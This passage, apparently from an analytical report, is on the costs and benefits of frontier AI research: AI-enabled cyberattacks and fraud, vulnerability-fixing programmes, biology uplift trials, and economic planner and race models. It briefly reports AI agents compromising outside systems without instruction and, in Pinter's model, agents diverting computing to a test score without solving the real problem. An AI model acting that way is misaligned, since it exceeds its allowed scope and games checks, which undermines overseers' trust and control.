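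Losses from AI-assisted fraud are better documented but less closely tied to frontier research. In 2024, an employee of the British engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent criminals about 25 million dollars after a video call in which AI imitated the firm's chief financial officer and other colleagues. But imitating a face or voice doesn't require the most capable language model. Someone who added all AI-assisted fraud to $h$ would therefore blame frontier capability research for harm that cheaper and older systems can do.

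GTG-1002 and the August 2025 hacker both used a closed model through the developer's own service, so the lag in open-weight models offers no protection against this kind of misuse. Anthropic could find these cases in its own records, but nobody keeps such records when an attacker runs a downloaded model on a private computer. Attackers also have a reason to choose downloaded models because the safeguards are missing. The small number of confirmed cases with open-weight models is therefore weak evidence that such misuse is rare, and the known cases don't show that closed models cause most of the harm.

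Attackers are also moving quickly. Digital Today, citing a Google report, describes attacks on two software tools about 10 and 20 hours after a flaw was announced. The speed alone is weak evidence that AI helped, because skilled people could write attacks within a day before AI models could.

In 2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's own agents also compromised other organisations' systems, as Epoch AI describes. These intrusions were failures of control rather than misuse, because nobody had told the agents to attack those systems.

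### Can AI help a novice in a biology laboratory?

There is no public record of a biological attack in which a frontier model played an important part. Researchers can instead test whether access to AI helps people with little training do relevant laboratory work. Hong and colleagues published the largest such trial in February 2026. They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models from mid-2025 or only the internet while attempting a series of tasks similar to laboratory work with viruses.

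The two groups did not differ significantly on the main outcome, completing the core tasks in the series. About 5 per cent of the group with AI succeeded, compared with about 7 per cent of the group without it. These were only roughly four and five people, so the trial could easily have missed a large effect on this outcome. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, and the researchers concluded that AI was associated with a modest benefit.

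The trial is good evidence that having a chatbot in 2025 was not enough to let just anyone do complicated laboratory work. A lack of practical skill still held most people back. The trial is much weaker evidence about people who already have training, or about late 2026, because the models have improved a great deal. It measured help with laboratory tasks, not attempts at harm, so even a large difference would not have shown that attacks would increase.

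### What have defenders gained?

The ability to find software flaws is equally useful for fixing and exploiting them. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to give defenders first access to Mythos Preview. eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* describes the participants as selected cloud, security, financial and infrastructure organisations. OpenAI started a similar programme for trusted partners a month later, according to Epoch AI's *Data on cyber vulnerabilities* (2026).

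The number of disclosed software flaws rose sharply after the announcement of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI counted serious flaws published by 21 major software organisations, including Microsoft, Google and Linux. The monthly record before the announcement was about 490. The total reached about 1,550 in June 2026 and 2,500 in July. Epoch AI thinks AI almost certainly caused some of the increase, though the publicity may also have led people to look harder for flaws.

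Disclosing a software vulnerability does not by itself protect users. Anthropic uses Claude models to search open-source software for vulnerabilities, reports what it finds to the maintainers, and publishes a running count of the results.

| Stage | Findings by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms as real | 6,009 |
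| Reported to maintainers, with or without outside review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

Maintainers have fixed about 12 per cent of the flaws reported to them. That share should rise because many reports are recent, but a fix helps only the people who install it, and the figure does not include installations. Human labour is the bottleneck. Anthropic says it has confirmed more flaws than it has the capacity to report.

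The firms confirmed 94 per cent of the findings they reviewed, but they had reviewed only a sixth of the total. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that the software company Echo, commenting on an earlier version of these figures, cautioned that the reviewed findings were probably not a random sample, so the high rate may apply only to the best candidates.

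It is also hard to say how much harm the fixes prevent, because attackers never use most software flaws. Some of the fixed flaws were so hard to find that they posed little danger until AI models could find them, so fixing them mostly removes a danger that the same capability research created. Fixing flaws that skilled attackers could already have found, or were secretly using, is a clearer gain. In the three-country model, this gain is one of the wider benefits that raise the optimum.

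### Who benefits, and is there enough time?

Fixes to open-source software reach people who did not help pay for them. Anthropic's list includes a flaw in DHIS2, a health data system that many low- and middle-income countries use. A health ministry without access to Mythos Preview can install the fix for free. Fixes to Linux or OpenSSL, which computers worldwide use, bring similar benefits.

Early access to the model itself is much less even. Glasswing's launch partners were mostly large American companies. A hospital that depends on a locally written records system gains nothing from the partners' work on other software, and its own programmers can't use Mythos Preview to check the code. Foreign defenders' access can also depend on decisions in Washington. eWeek reports that a US directive forced Anthropic to disable another of its models, Fable 5, worldwide.

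Chinese companies have tried to provide an alternative. The security company 360 claimed in June 2026 that its own system matched Mythos Preview at finding flaws, but Baptista and Chen say nobody had independently verified this. Z.ai's security partners had a head start with GLM-5.3 until the company released the weights publicly. Defenders outside these programmes may first get to use such a model when its weights are released, but attackers get it on the same day.

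The case for early access depends on what its participants can finish before then. A simple calculation shows how sensitive this is to the lag. Suppose defenders take two months to find and fix a flaw, and that every three months half of the remaining vulnerable systems install the fix. After $L$ months, the share still exposed is

$$E=\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{(L-2)/3}.$$

In this invented example, finding and fixing a flaw takes two months. If attackers get an equally capable open-weight model after ten months, the top of AISI's range for 2025, 16 per cent of systems are still exposed. With a lag of seven months the share is 31 per cent, and with four months it is 63 per cent. If finding and fixing the flaw takes four months instead of two, every system is still exposed after four months. Losing a few months can therefore matter a great deal, but installing fixes faster can make up for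 a shorter lag.

The calculation is too optimistic in one respect, because a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview built 16 working attacks from 39 recent fixes to Firefox and Windows. Open-weight models can now do some of this too. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox fixes into working attacks for six releases, for about $1,000 each, after the fixes became public but before users received the update. A published fix can therefore put users at greater risk until they install it.

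Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that in June 2026 leaders of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was only months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. A lag of six months is useful to a browser maker that can update most of its users within weeks. It helps a hospital much less if its equipment runs software that nobody maintains, because there is no fix to install however long the lag lasts. The hospital may have to disconnect or replace the equipment, and either takes time and money.

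## How much frontier research would be best for society?

Economists usually find the social optimum by imagining a planner who controls investment, cares about everyone in the model and has no rivals. The three-country model used this approach with constant benefits and harms. In more elaborate planner models, people can grow richer, live longer, learn about dangers or die out. The results range from accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to never using the technology, and small changes in the assumptions can move a model from one to the other.

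### A planner who sees only benefits

Epoch AI's GATE model leaves out the dangers of AI. Its planner divides the world economy's output between consumption, AI research, computing hardware and other capital to maximise the present value of consumption. More computing power and better algorithms let AI take over more tasks, which raises output and pays for further investment.

GATE's optional setting for wider benefits reduces the share of the return on hardware and software research that the planner counts. Running the model again with the full return shows how much investment is missing. GATE doesn't estimate the reduction, so the result depends directly on the value the user chooses. With Lucking and colleagues' averages for US firms, the planner would count about a quarter of the return, but frontier developers may be far from average.

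### How much risk is growth worth?

*The A.I. Dilemma*, by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), considers AI that could make everyone much richer but might also kill everyone. In the simpler of his two models, each year of using the AI raises consumption by 10 per cent and carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction, and the planner chooses when to stop. Jones says he made up the extinction figure to show how the trade-off works.

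The planner needs a way to compare lives with consumption. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about 250,000 dollars, roughly six times average consumption. One more year of AI therefore brings a gain of 10 per cent of a year's consumption, at the cost of a 1 per cent chance of losing something worth 600 per cent. The gain of 10 beats the expected loss of 6, so the planner continues. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to consumption. If $v(c)$ is that ratio at consumption $c$, $g$ is the growth rate and $\delta$ the yearly risk, the planner stops when

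$$v(c)=\frac{g}{\delta},$$

which here means when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption.

How soon that happens depends on how fast the value of extra consumption falls, which economists describe with $\gamma$. When someone's consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much to them if $\gamma$ is 1, a quarter as much if it is 2, and an eighth as much if it is 3. With $\gamma=1$, the planner uses the AI for 40 years, consumption rises 55-fold, and the total risk of extinction is 33 per cent. With $\gamma=2$, the planner stops after four and a half years, with consumption up 57 per cent and a total risk of 4 per cent. With $\gamma=3$, the total risk is 2 per cent. But if the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, the expected loss from the first year is 12 and the gain is only 10, so the planner never starts in any of the three cases.

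In Jones's second model, society takes the whole risk at once, when it adopts the AI. He calculates the highest risk worth taking, allowing that AI may also cure diseases and cut the death rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent a year. He also tries an extreme case in which AI makes consumption infinite.

| $\gamma$ | 10% growth | 10% growth, deaths halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, deaths halved |
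|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

The middle row is easy to work through. With $\gamma=2$, a year of life at consumption $c$ is worth $7-1/c$, where $c=1$ is the US average today. A year is worth 6 now and can never be worth more than 7, however rich people become. Adding up all future years for each person alive today, including their descendants, gives

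$$W=\frac{7}{r+m}-\frac{1}{r+m+g},$$

where $m$ is the death rate and $r$, the discount rate minus the birth rate, is 1 per cent. Without AI, growth is 2 per cent and $W$ is 325. With AI and 10 per cent growth it is 341.7. The planner will risk losing everything for this only if the chance of survival is at least 325/341.7, so the highest acceptable risk is 4.9 per cent. Halving the death rate raises $W$ to 458, and the acceptable risk to 29 per cent. Longer lives add more years, and those years don't lose value as people get more of them, as extra consumption does.

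Caring more about future generations can raise or lower the acceptable risk. When Jones lowers $r$ to −0.45 per cent in the case of infinite consumption and $\gamma=2$, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if death rates stay the same, because the planner has more to lose. If AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30 to 91 per cent, because every later generation lives longer too.

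These high figures support haste less than they seem to, because the planner can only adopt the AI now or never. If adopting today carried a 20 per cent risk of extinction in the case with $\gamma=2$, 10 per cent growth and halved deaths, the planner would accept, since the cutoff is 29 per cent. But by the same formula, the planner would prefer to wait ten years if waiting reduced the risk to 17 per cent. Jones says that safety investment may make a delay worthwhile. An online extension of his model, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, calculates the best length of pause. According to a correction from August 2025, a coding error had produced the wrong optimum, and with the error fixed a pause is best in some cases.

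Jones has a misaligned superintelligence in mind, but his limits apply equally to misuse that kills the same number of people on average. This is because his planner treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of people, an assumption that he acknowledges many people would reject.

### Is it better to wait and learn?

Society may learn how dangerous a technology is before using it everywhere. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a planner who decides when each sector of the economy switches to a new technology such as generative AI. The new technology improves faster than the old one, but it may turn out to have many harmful uses. If it does, the damage is proportional to how good the technology has become, and some sectors can't switch back.

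In their numerical example, the chance that such a disaster will ever happen is 20 per cent, and if it is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Each year without a disaster lowers the planner's estimate of that chance, to about 8 per cent after 20 years and 3 per cent after 40. Damage in a sector is one to five times its output, and half the sectors that have switched to the new technology cannot switch back. If output from the new technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year, against 2 per cent for the old, the planner takes about 40 years to adopt it everywhere.

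If the new technology grows by 3.8 per cent, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Faster growth slows adoption when damages are large, because it makes a later disaster more damaging and makes the distant future so rich that a few years' delay matters little by comparison. Where a sector's damage is smaller than its output, faster growth speeds adoption up.

These long waits also depend heavily on the example's assumption that the new technology is no better than the old one in the first year, so the planner gives up nothing at first by waiting. In the slower-growth case, Acemoglu and Lensman's formula implies that no sector should adopt for about 18 years. If the technology were 50 per cent better from the start, about an eighth of sectors should adopt it immediately, and the rest within 30 years. They ask readers to interpret their conclusions with caution, and the figure of 40 years in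 particular shouldn't be read as a forecast for AI.

They also assume that society learns at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024) instead assumes that people discover AI's harms by using it, so faster adoption may be justified as long as they can reverse it. Which view is right probably depends on the harm, since a bank can switch off a faulty chatbot but nobody can recall an open-weight model that helps with break-ins.

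Testing a product on a small group may let society learn about its harms without taking the full risk. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) models an AI developer who can release a product to everyone or try it on a limited group first, then release or withdraw it. Suppose a product is worth 10 a year to its users and does either 0 or 30 a year in harm to outsiders, with equal probability. Releasing it without a test brings an expected loss of 5 a year. If a test can reveal whether the product is harmful, society can release it if it is harmless and withdraw it otherwise, for an expected gain of 5 a year once the test is over.

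The developer may disagree. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that developers are more optimistic than the public and bear only one person's share of the harm to outsiders. A developer who puts the chance of harm at 10 per cent expects a loss to outsiders of only 3, and will want to release the product to everyone immediately. In their model, the best policy has a regulator choose first between immediate release and a test of a set size, and later between full release and withdrawal.

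In the model, the chance of learning something depends on the number of testers. For misuse, who the testers are probably matters more, since a million honest users may never try what one criminal gang would. Red-teaming, in which experts deliberately look for weaknesses, is better suited to this problem, and Guerreiro and colleagues count it as a form of testing. The model also assumes that withdrawing a system in the second period stops the harm, so again it does not apply to systems whose weights have been published.

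### Can there be too much AI in one sector and too little in another?

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* and *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, firms that ignore some of the harm always move too fast. Gabor Pinter of the Bank for International Settlements finds an exception in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), which models firms that hand computing capacity to AI agents. Each agent's objective combines its firm's profit with a score that the firm's owner doesn't value, such as credit for passing a test without solving the real problem. As agents divert more capacity to raising the score, a loss that hits every firm becomes more likely.

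Prices partly limit this diversion. When agents do less useful work, firms want fewer workers, wages fall, and useful work becomes more profitable at the margin, which gives agents a reason to return to it. The risk of a common loss increases diversion. If there is a 10 per cent chance of losing half of all income, useful work is worth 5 per cent less to agents, while the test score is worth as much as before. Agents then divert more effort from useful work, which raises the risk further.

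An investor who buys more AI capacity ignores three effects on everyone else. The extra capacity raises wages, which weakens the discipline from prices. It also makes a common loss more likely, which hurts people directly and encourages other firms' agents to divert more. With one sector, and under conditions Pinter sets out, ignoring each of these effects leads to too much investment, and a small coordinated cut in investment makes people better off.

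With two sectors, the market can instead invest too little in AI. In Pinter's example, one sector makes consumer devices, the other makes software, and final products need both. More AI capacity in the device sector leads to more devices but also more diversion there. Software becomes relatively scarce and its price rises, so the agents in the software sector do more useful work. This gain can outweigh the extra diversion in the device sector, in which case the market had invested too little in AI for devices. The result disappears if customers can easily substitute one product for the other, so it shows only that underinvestment is possible.

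Pinter's result on safety spending is closer to the error of composition. Firms can pay for checks that make their agents less inclined to divert capacity. If all firms simply spend more on checks, rising wages undo part of the benefit, so people may be no better off. But moving a little money from AI capacity to checks can reduce the danger without reducing useful output. To estimate roughly how large the problem is, Pinter asked frontier AI models to suggest realistic values. Their central answers imply fairly little diversion, but this is weak evidence because the values are language models' guesses, not measurements.

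### Faster science against engineered pandemics

The closest match to the trade-off between spillovers and misuse comes from outside AI. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2023), Matt Clancy, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, asks whether faster science is worth having if it also helps people make dangerous viruses. He compares the world as it is with one in which all science stops for a year.

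A simple version of the argument takes a parent who cares equally about a child and a grandchild. A year of science brings the danger forward by a year, so both face an extra chance $d$ of losing their lives' value $U$. The benefits arrive later and reach only the grandchild. Higher income makes that life 0.125 per cent better, and better health adds 0.261 per cent. Science is worth it if

$$2dU<(0.00125+0.00261)\,U,$$

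or if $d$ is below about 0.2 per cent a year.

Clancy's full model covers everyone on Earth. The danger begins in 15 years, and the benefits of today's science take 74 years to reach the average person, with 20 for a discovery to become useful technology in rich countries and 54 for the technology to spread. The model also includes a 2 per cent chance each year that the world changes so much, perhaps because of AI, that we can no longer learn anything from past trends. The break-even danger is an extra 0.1545 per cent chance of death per person per year, or 0.1315 per cent with a more realistic treatment of health. For comparison, covid-19 killed about 0.1 per cent of the world's population in 2021.

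Clancy estimates the actual danger using a tournament in which forecasters debated long-run risks. It included up to 89 "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate short-term predictions, and 14 biosecurity specialists.

| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Extra yearly chance of death | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Return on science, if 69 without the danger | 68 | 48 |
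| Yearly chance of extinction | 0.00016% | 0.02286% |
| Years of present world welfare the future must be worth before science does net harm | 18,967 | 95 |

The first two rows favour science by a wide margin. Even on the specialists' forecast, spending on science returns 48 times as much as giving the same money to someone who earns 50,000 dollars a year, down from 69 times. The danger would have to be more than three times what the specialists expect for science to only break even. The result hardly changes if the danger starts at once instead of in 15 years.

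Including the risk of extinction can change the answer. The specialists think extinction is about 140 times as likely as the superforecasters do. On the specialists' figures, a planner should pause science if the future beyond the next great change is worth more than about a century of life as it is now, and many people would value it more than that. On the superforecasters' figures, that future would have to be worth almost 19,000 years of present life to justify a pause. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, but when well-informed people disagree this much, neither answer is secure.

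Science may also make the danger smaller. In Clancy's model, the danger lasts about 50 years on average, since the chance of the world changing completely is 2 per cent a year. Starting it a year earlier therefore adds about 2 per cent to the total risk of extinction, and science would have to make every later year about 2 per cent safer to compensate. Clancy roughly estimates that a year of better science would make them only 0.26 per cent safer. If adoption is incomplete and people realise only half the possible benefit of a new safeguard, research has to produce safeguards that could cut the danger by 4 per cent.

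The 0.26 per cent figure may be too low for several reasons. Medical research responded to covid-19 even more strongly than the expected deaths would suggest, and the specialists expect the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic to fall from 0.41 per cent before 2050 to 0.13 per cent afterwards. If science brings forward both the start and the end of the dangerous period, people don't spend longer in it. Science also does no extra harm if the dangerous knowledge is already published and only AI is needed to make it usable. The danger then depends on AI research, which Clancy leaves out because most of it happens in companies rather than universities. His figures therefore can't be applied directly to a frontier developer, whose benefits and dangers may both arrive much sooner.

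### A national planner or a global one?

The planner's answer also depends on whose gains and losses count, and most of these models have only one population.

| Model | What the planner chooses | The danger | Whose harm counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI (GATE) | Investment in AI | None | No harm in the model |
| Jones | Whether or how long to use AI | Extinction | All humanity |
| Acemoglu and Lensman | When each sector adopts AI | Harmful uses | One economy |
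| Guerreiro and colleagues | Test, release or withdraw | Harm to non-users | One society |
| Pinter | AI capacity | Diverted computing capacity | One economy |
| Clancy | A year of science or none | Engineered pandemics | Everyone in the world |

None of them compares a national planner with a global one, but some of the formulas allow it. In Clancy's model, the benefits of science take 74 years to reach the average person, while an engineered virus could cross the world in weeks. A planner who cared only about a rich country with leading scientists would wait 20 years for the benefits. Changing only the delay to 20 years in his simpler model raises the break-even danger from about 0.15 to about 0.3 per cent a year. If the danger fell between those two levels, only the national planner would go ahead. Both forecasts of ordinary pandemic deaths are below this range, so for now both planners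 would go ahead. They are more likely to disagree over the risk of extinction, where the specialists' break-even is much closer to values that people hold.

The national planner can also spend too little on research. The United States has only 4 per cent of the world's people, so a planner who counted only Americans would leave out most of the people science helps. Where science is safe, that planner would spend less on it than would be best for the world.

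In Jones's simpler model, the number of people cancels out because everyone who faces the risk also shares in the growth. Suppose instead that AI carries a 1 per cent yearly risk for the whole world but brings 10 per cent growth to only some of it, and that people are otherwise alike. A global planner would then start using AI only if at least 60 per cent of the people at risk shared in the growth. A national planner whose citizens all shared in it would start whatever the share worldwide, and with $\gamma=1$ would continue for 40 years.

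Acemoglu and Lensman's results for private firms are a fair guide to misuse that does its damage abroad, because a government that ignores foreign victims is in the same position as a firm that pays for only part of the damage. In their example, firms count all the damage in the safest sector but less than half in the most dangerous one. By their formula, full adoption then comes after about 30 years instead of a little over 40 in the slower-growth case, and after about 40 instead of almost 60 in the faster-growth case. Firms may also adopt AI in the wrong order. Likewise, a use of AI that does little damage at home but a great deal abroad would come earlier in a national plan than in a global one.

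In the three-country model, a national planner would leave the developer's choice unchanged. The planner counts the contest gain as the developer does, because the losses fall on foreign rivals, and both ignore the same foreign benefits and harms.

Even national planners who counted everyone might disagree about how much risk to take. With $\gamma=2$ and a yearly extinction risk of 2 per cent, Jones's planner for the United States never uses the AI. In a country with half the consumption per person, a year of life is worth only 2.5 years' consumption. The same formula implies that this country's planner would use the AI for more than five years and accept a 10 per cent chance of extinction. Poorer people have more reason to accept the risk because they gain more from growth. But this holds only if the growth reaches them, and most of them live in countries without a frontier developer.

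## Why do rival developers race, and how far does it take them from the joint optimum?

Rival developers race because one that waits for safety research to catch up may lose its customers to another company, or its country's military lead to another state. Race models estimate how much safety or time the rivals give up by racing, usually by comparing the race with what they would choose if they decided together. This joint optimum is better for the rivals than racing, but it doesn't include the effects on anyone else.

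### Cutting safety to finish first

Many later models build on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which $n$ teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability $x$ between 0 and $\mu$ and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest $x-s$ wins. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, $1-\eta$ if a rival's AI works, and 0 after a disaster. The enmity $\eta$ is 0 if a team doesn't care who wins and 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

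Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, so each wins with probability $1/n$. Cutting safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises a team's chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of losing is worth $s\eta$. The cut also makes a disaster more likely when the team would have won anyway, which costs $\varepsilon/n$. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, so each team chooses

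$$s=\frac{\mu}{\eta n},$$

or full safety if this is above 1. With $\mu=1$ and $\eta=1$, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 80 per cent. If all the teams chose full safety together, each would win just as often and there would be no disaster.

A team that knows only its own capability takes more risk the weaker it is. If everyone's capability is public, the outcome depends on the leader's margin $\Delta$ over the runner-up. To overtake a leader with safety $s$, the runner-up must cut its own safety below $s-\Delta$, which lowers its chance of success to the same level. If it concedes, it gets $(1-\eta)s$, because it values a rival's success at only $1-\eta$ times its own. The runner-up therefore concedes as long as the leader's safety is at most $\Delta/\eta$, and the leader chooses that level, which is low when the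 race is close.

The table gives the chance of disaster when $\eta=1$, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas. A larger $\mu$ makes capability matter more relative to cutting corners.

| $\mu$ | Teams | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | All know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 4 | 2 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
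| 4 | 5 | 20% | 33% | 45% |

More teams and more knowledge usually make the race more dangerous, but Armstrong and colleagues found exceptions to both. When each team knows only its own capability, a weak team can win only if all the others are weak too, which becomes less likely as more teams join. With $\eta=0.5$ and $\mu=6$, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1 to 0.5 per cent. Public knowledge can also be safer than private knowledge if enmity is low and capability matters little.

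### What rivals know about each other

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the developer with the highest score always wins, however small the lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck affect who wins. Two states compete to build a dangerous military technology, and a state whose score is higher by $k$ has odds of $\exp(mk)$ to 1 of winning. They call $m$ the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 per cent chance of winning when $m=1$ and a 65 per cent chance when $m=6$.

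Risk generally rises with decisiveness, because cutting corners then makes winning more certain. Public knowledge can reduce risk if rivals learn that they are far apart, since the weaker one then has little reason to take risks. It can also increase risk, because rivals who learn that they are almost level both cut safety sharply. In the main example, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when $m$ is below about 6 and more dangerous when $m$ is above that.

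Nobody has measured $m$ for AI. Open-weight models catch up within about six months, which suggests that a small lead doesn't settle the commercial race for long. A lead could matter much more once AI systems do most AI research, since the leader's advantage might then grow.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the effects with the Cold War. In the late 1950s Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of long-range missiles, hoping that the United States would give way. The US Air Force believed that it was far behind, and the country built missiles quickly. In 1961 the United States learned that it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The episode fits the model's prediction for private information, but it does not test that prediction, since other episodes might fit less well.

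One of their extensions assumes that the loser's safety matters as much as the winner's, which is closer to AI, where several developers release powerful models. Each side then loses speed by taking care, while its rival shares the benefit. With no information about capability and an enmity of 0.9, safety falls to 55 per cent of what it would be if only the winner's care counted, unless it was already at the maximum.

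### How much speed does the contest add?

In these two models, speed matters only as a way to win. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models time directly and estimates how much longer development would take if all labs had to move together. Three labs go through a "takeoff period", which runs from an AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab gives a fixed share of its computing power to capability research and 5 per cent to safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers.

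The danger is loss of control, and a catastrophe at any of the three labs destroys what all of them stand to gain. Safety knowledge builds up with time, and a year of it reduces the danger at every later level of capability to about 36 per cent of what it would have been. A lab that slows down therefore knows more about safety when it reaches each level, but it also keeps dangerous models in use for longer.

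Gan adds up the monthly danger over the whole period to get a cumulative hazard $H$, and the probability of catastrophe is $1-e^{-H}$. The value of a month is the amount by which one more month of delay lowers $H$. A lab keeps slowing down while a month is worth more than its hurdle, which is

$$\rho+(N-1)\rho+\kappa(N-1)\pi,$$

where $N$ is the number of labs. The three terms are three reasons to hurry:

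- **Discounting.** Income is worth more the sooner it comes. The discount rate $\rho$ is 0.25 per cent a month.
- **Uncounted hazard.** A catastrophe costs all three labs, but each counts only its own third of the loss. This adds 0.5 per cent.
- **The contest.** Arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, whose share $\pi$ of the industry's final value is one half. The sensitivity $\kappa$ is 0.075 a month, so a lab one year ahead of two level rivals wins with a probability of 55 per cent instead of 33. This adds 7.5 per cent.

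A racing lab thus accepts a month's delay only if it lowers cumulative hazard by at least 8.25 percentage points. Under a common rule that sets the same research share for every lab, the threshold is only 0.25 points. The labs then arrive together, so none gains a place over another, and the contest no longer affects the decision, as in the three-country model.

| | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
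|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Race without uncounted hazard | 3.1% | About 37 months | 33% |
| Race without the contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

The contest's share of the gap between racing and the common rule depends on whether labs already count the full hazard. If they don't, removing the contest alone lowers the risk from 75 to 12 per cent, which closes 91 per cent of the gap. If they do, the risk starts at 33 per cent, and removing the contest closes only the remaining 39 per cent of the gap. The average of the two shares is 65 per cent. The order matters because the two forces multiply. A lab that counts only a third of the loss treats every gain from speed, including better odds of winning the prize, as three times as large relative to the danger.

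The common rule almost completely pauses capability research. Labs still finish in 69 months because their computing power doubles every six months, so even a tiny share of it eventually amounts to a lot of computing. If the rule is allowed to delay arrival by at most a year, the best research share is 7.7 per cent and the risk is still 47 per cent.

Gan also varies the number of labs. Two labs put 11 per cent of their computing power into research and face a 53 per cent risk, while four put in 95 per cent, the most they can, and face 81 per cent. In the three-country model, extra developers weakened the contest because each one's gain from it stayed fixed. In Gan's model, each new lab is another rival to take the prize from, so the incentive to hurry grows. If each new lab also brings its own danger, labs may slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan tried,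 from one lab to five.

One lab's restraint achieves little. If it cuts its research share to the common rule's 0.06 per cent, its rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent. The risk falls to 57 per cent, which is about a quarter of the improvement from binding every lab. More safety research also helps less than one would expect. When every lab raises its safety share from 5 to 25 per cent, racing labs increase their research share to 75 per cent and the risk falls to 53.6 per cent, compared with 4.1 per cent under a common rule with the same safety share. Gan therefore expects that the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on safety controls that six companies signed in September 2026, will not slow the race.

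### What the estimate depends on

The 18 months and the 75 per cent are judgements from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose the value of $\kappa$ that makes racing labs spend half their computing power on research, rather than measuring how strongly the market rewards an early arrival. These inputs partly determine how important the contest appears. If labs face that much danger and still move that fast, discounting and uncounted hazard can't fully explain it, so the contest must explain the rest.

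The gap to be explained is smaller when the danger is lower. If the risk at full speed is 25 per cent, the common rule lowers it to 3.8 per cent. Removing the contest closes 69 per cent of this gap if it is removed first and 20 per cent if it is removed second, an average of 44. If the risk at full speed is below about 12 per cent, labs would devote more than half their computing power to research even without a contest. In surveys, AI researchers' median estimates of the risk of catastrophe are 5 to 10 per cent. Those estimates don't assume a full-speed takeoff, so they should be lower than Gan's, but anyone who accepts them for a takeoff does not need the contest to explain why labs hurry.

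The common rule also maximises only the labs' joint payoff. It leaves out customers' gains from earlier AI, which makes it too slow for society, and other people's losses in a catastrophe, which makes it too fast. The 69 months are therefore not an estimate of the social optimum.

### Would publishing everything slow the race?

In Gan's model, if every lab published its capability findings immediately, labs would slow down to the pace of the common rule. They would all work from the same frontier, so none could get ahead and the race would end.

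A shared frontier would also eliminate the uncounted hazard. When labs work separately, a lab that speeds up gets the whole benefit of arriving earlier but bears only a third of the losses it makes more likely. On a shared frontier, its extra research moves everyone forward, but only a third as far as if all three labs had done it. Its benefit shrinks in the same proportion as its share of the loss, so it weighs the two as a joint planner would. Leakage discourages research, as it does in ordinary industries, but here it removes excess research rather than causing too little.

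The result holds only if labs publish all their findings immediately. If rivals learn of a finding three months late, the lab that made it has a three-month head start, which at Gan's value of $\kappa$ multiplies its odds against each rival by 1.25. Labs also have a strong incentive to keep their best findings secret, and would go on racing with whatever they withheld. Foreign rivals, which Gan leaves out, could read the publications and add secret work of their own. Publication would also let a careless developer match the frontier sooner, a risk the model doesn't count because it leaves out misuse.

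### When is slowing down in a firm's own interest?

In Gan's model, labs choose a speed once and never react to each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms watch each other's progress and can change speed at any time. After Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and other industry leaders called for slower development, Fudenberg and Koh asked when profit-seeking firms would slow down without government intervention.

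Each firm develops at a speed between 0 and 1. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of alignment research or public preparedness, rises at a constant speed $g < 1$. Development is safe while the leading firm's capability is below the threshold. When the leader's capability exceeds it, both firms face a hazard $\lambda$ of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profit grows at rate $\alpha$ with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate $\beta$ with its rival's. Firms can race at full speed or "pace" by keeping level with the threshold.

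The outcome depends on how large the hazard is. If it is the same everywhere above the threshold, there are three regions:

- **Below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$, firms race.** Racing together adds $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ to the growth of their profits, which more than makes up for the hazard. Both earn more than they would by pacing together.
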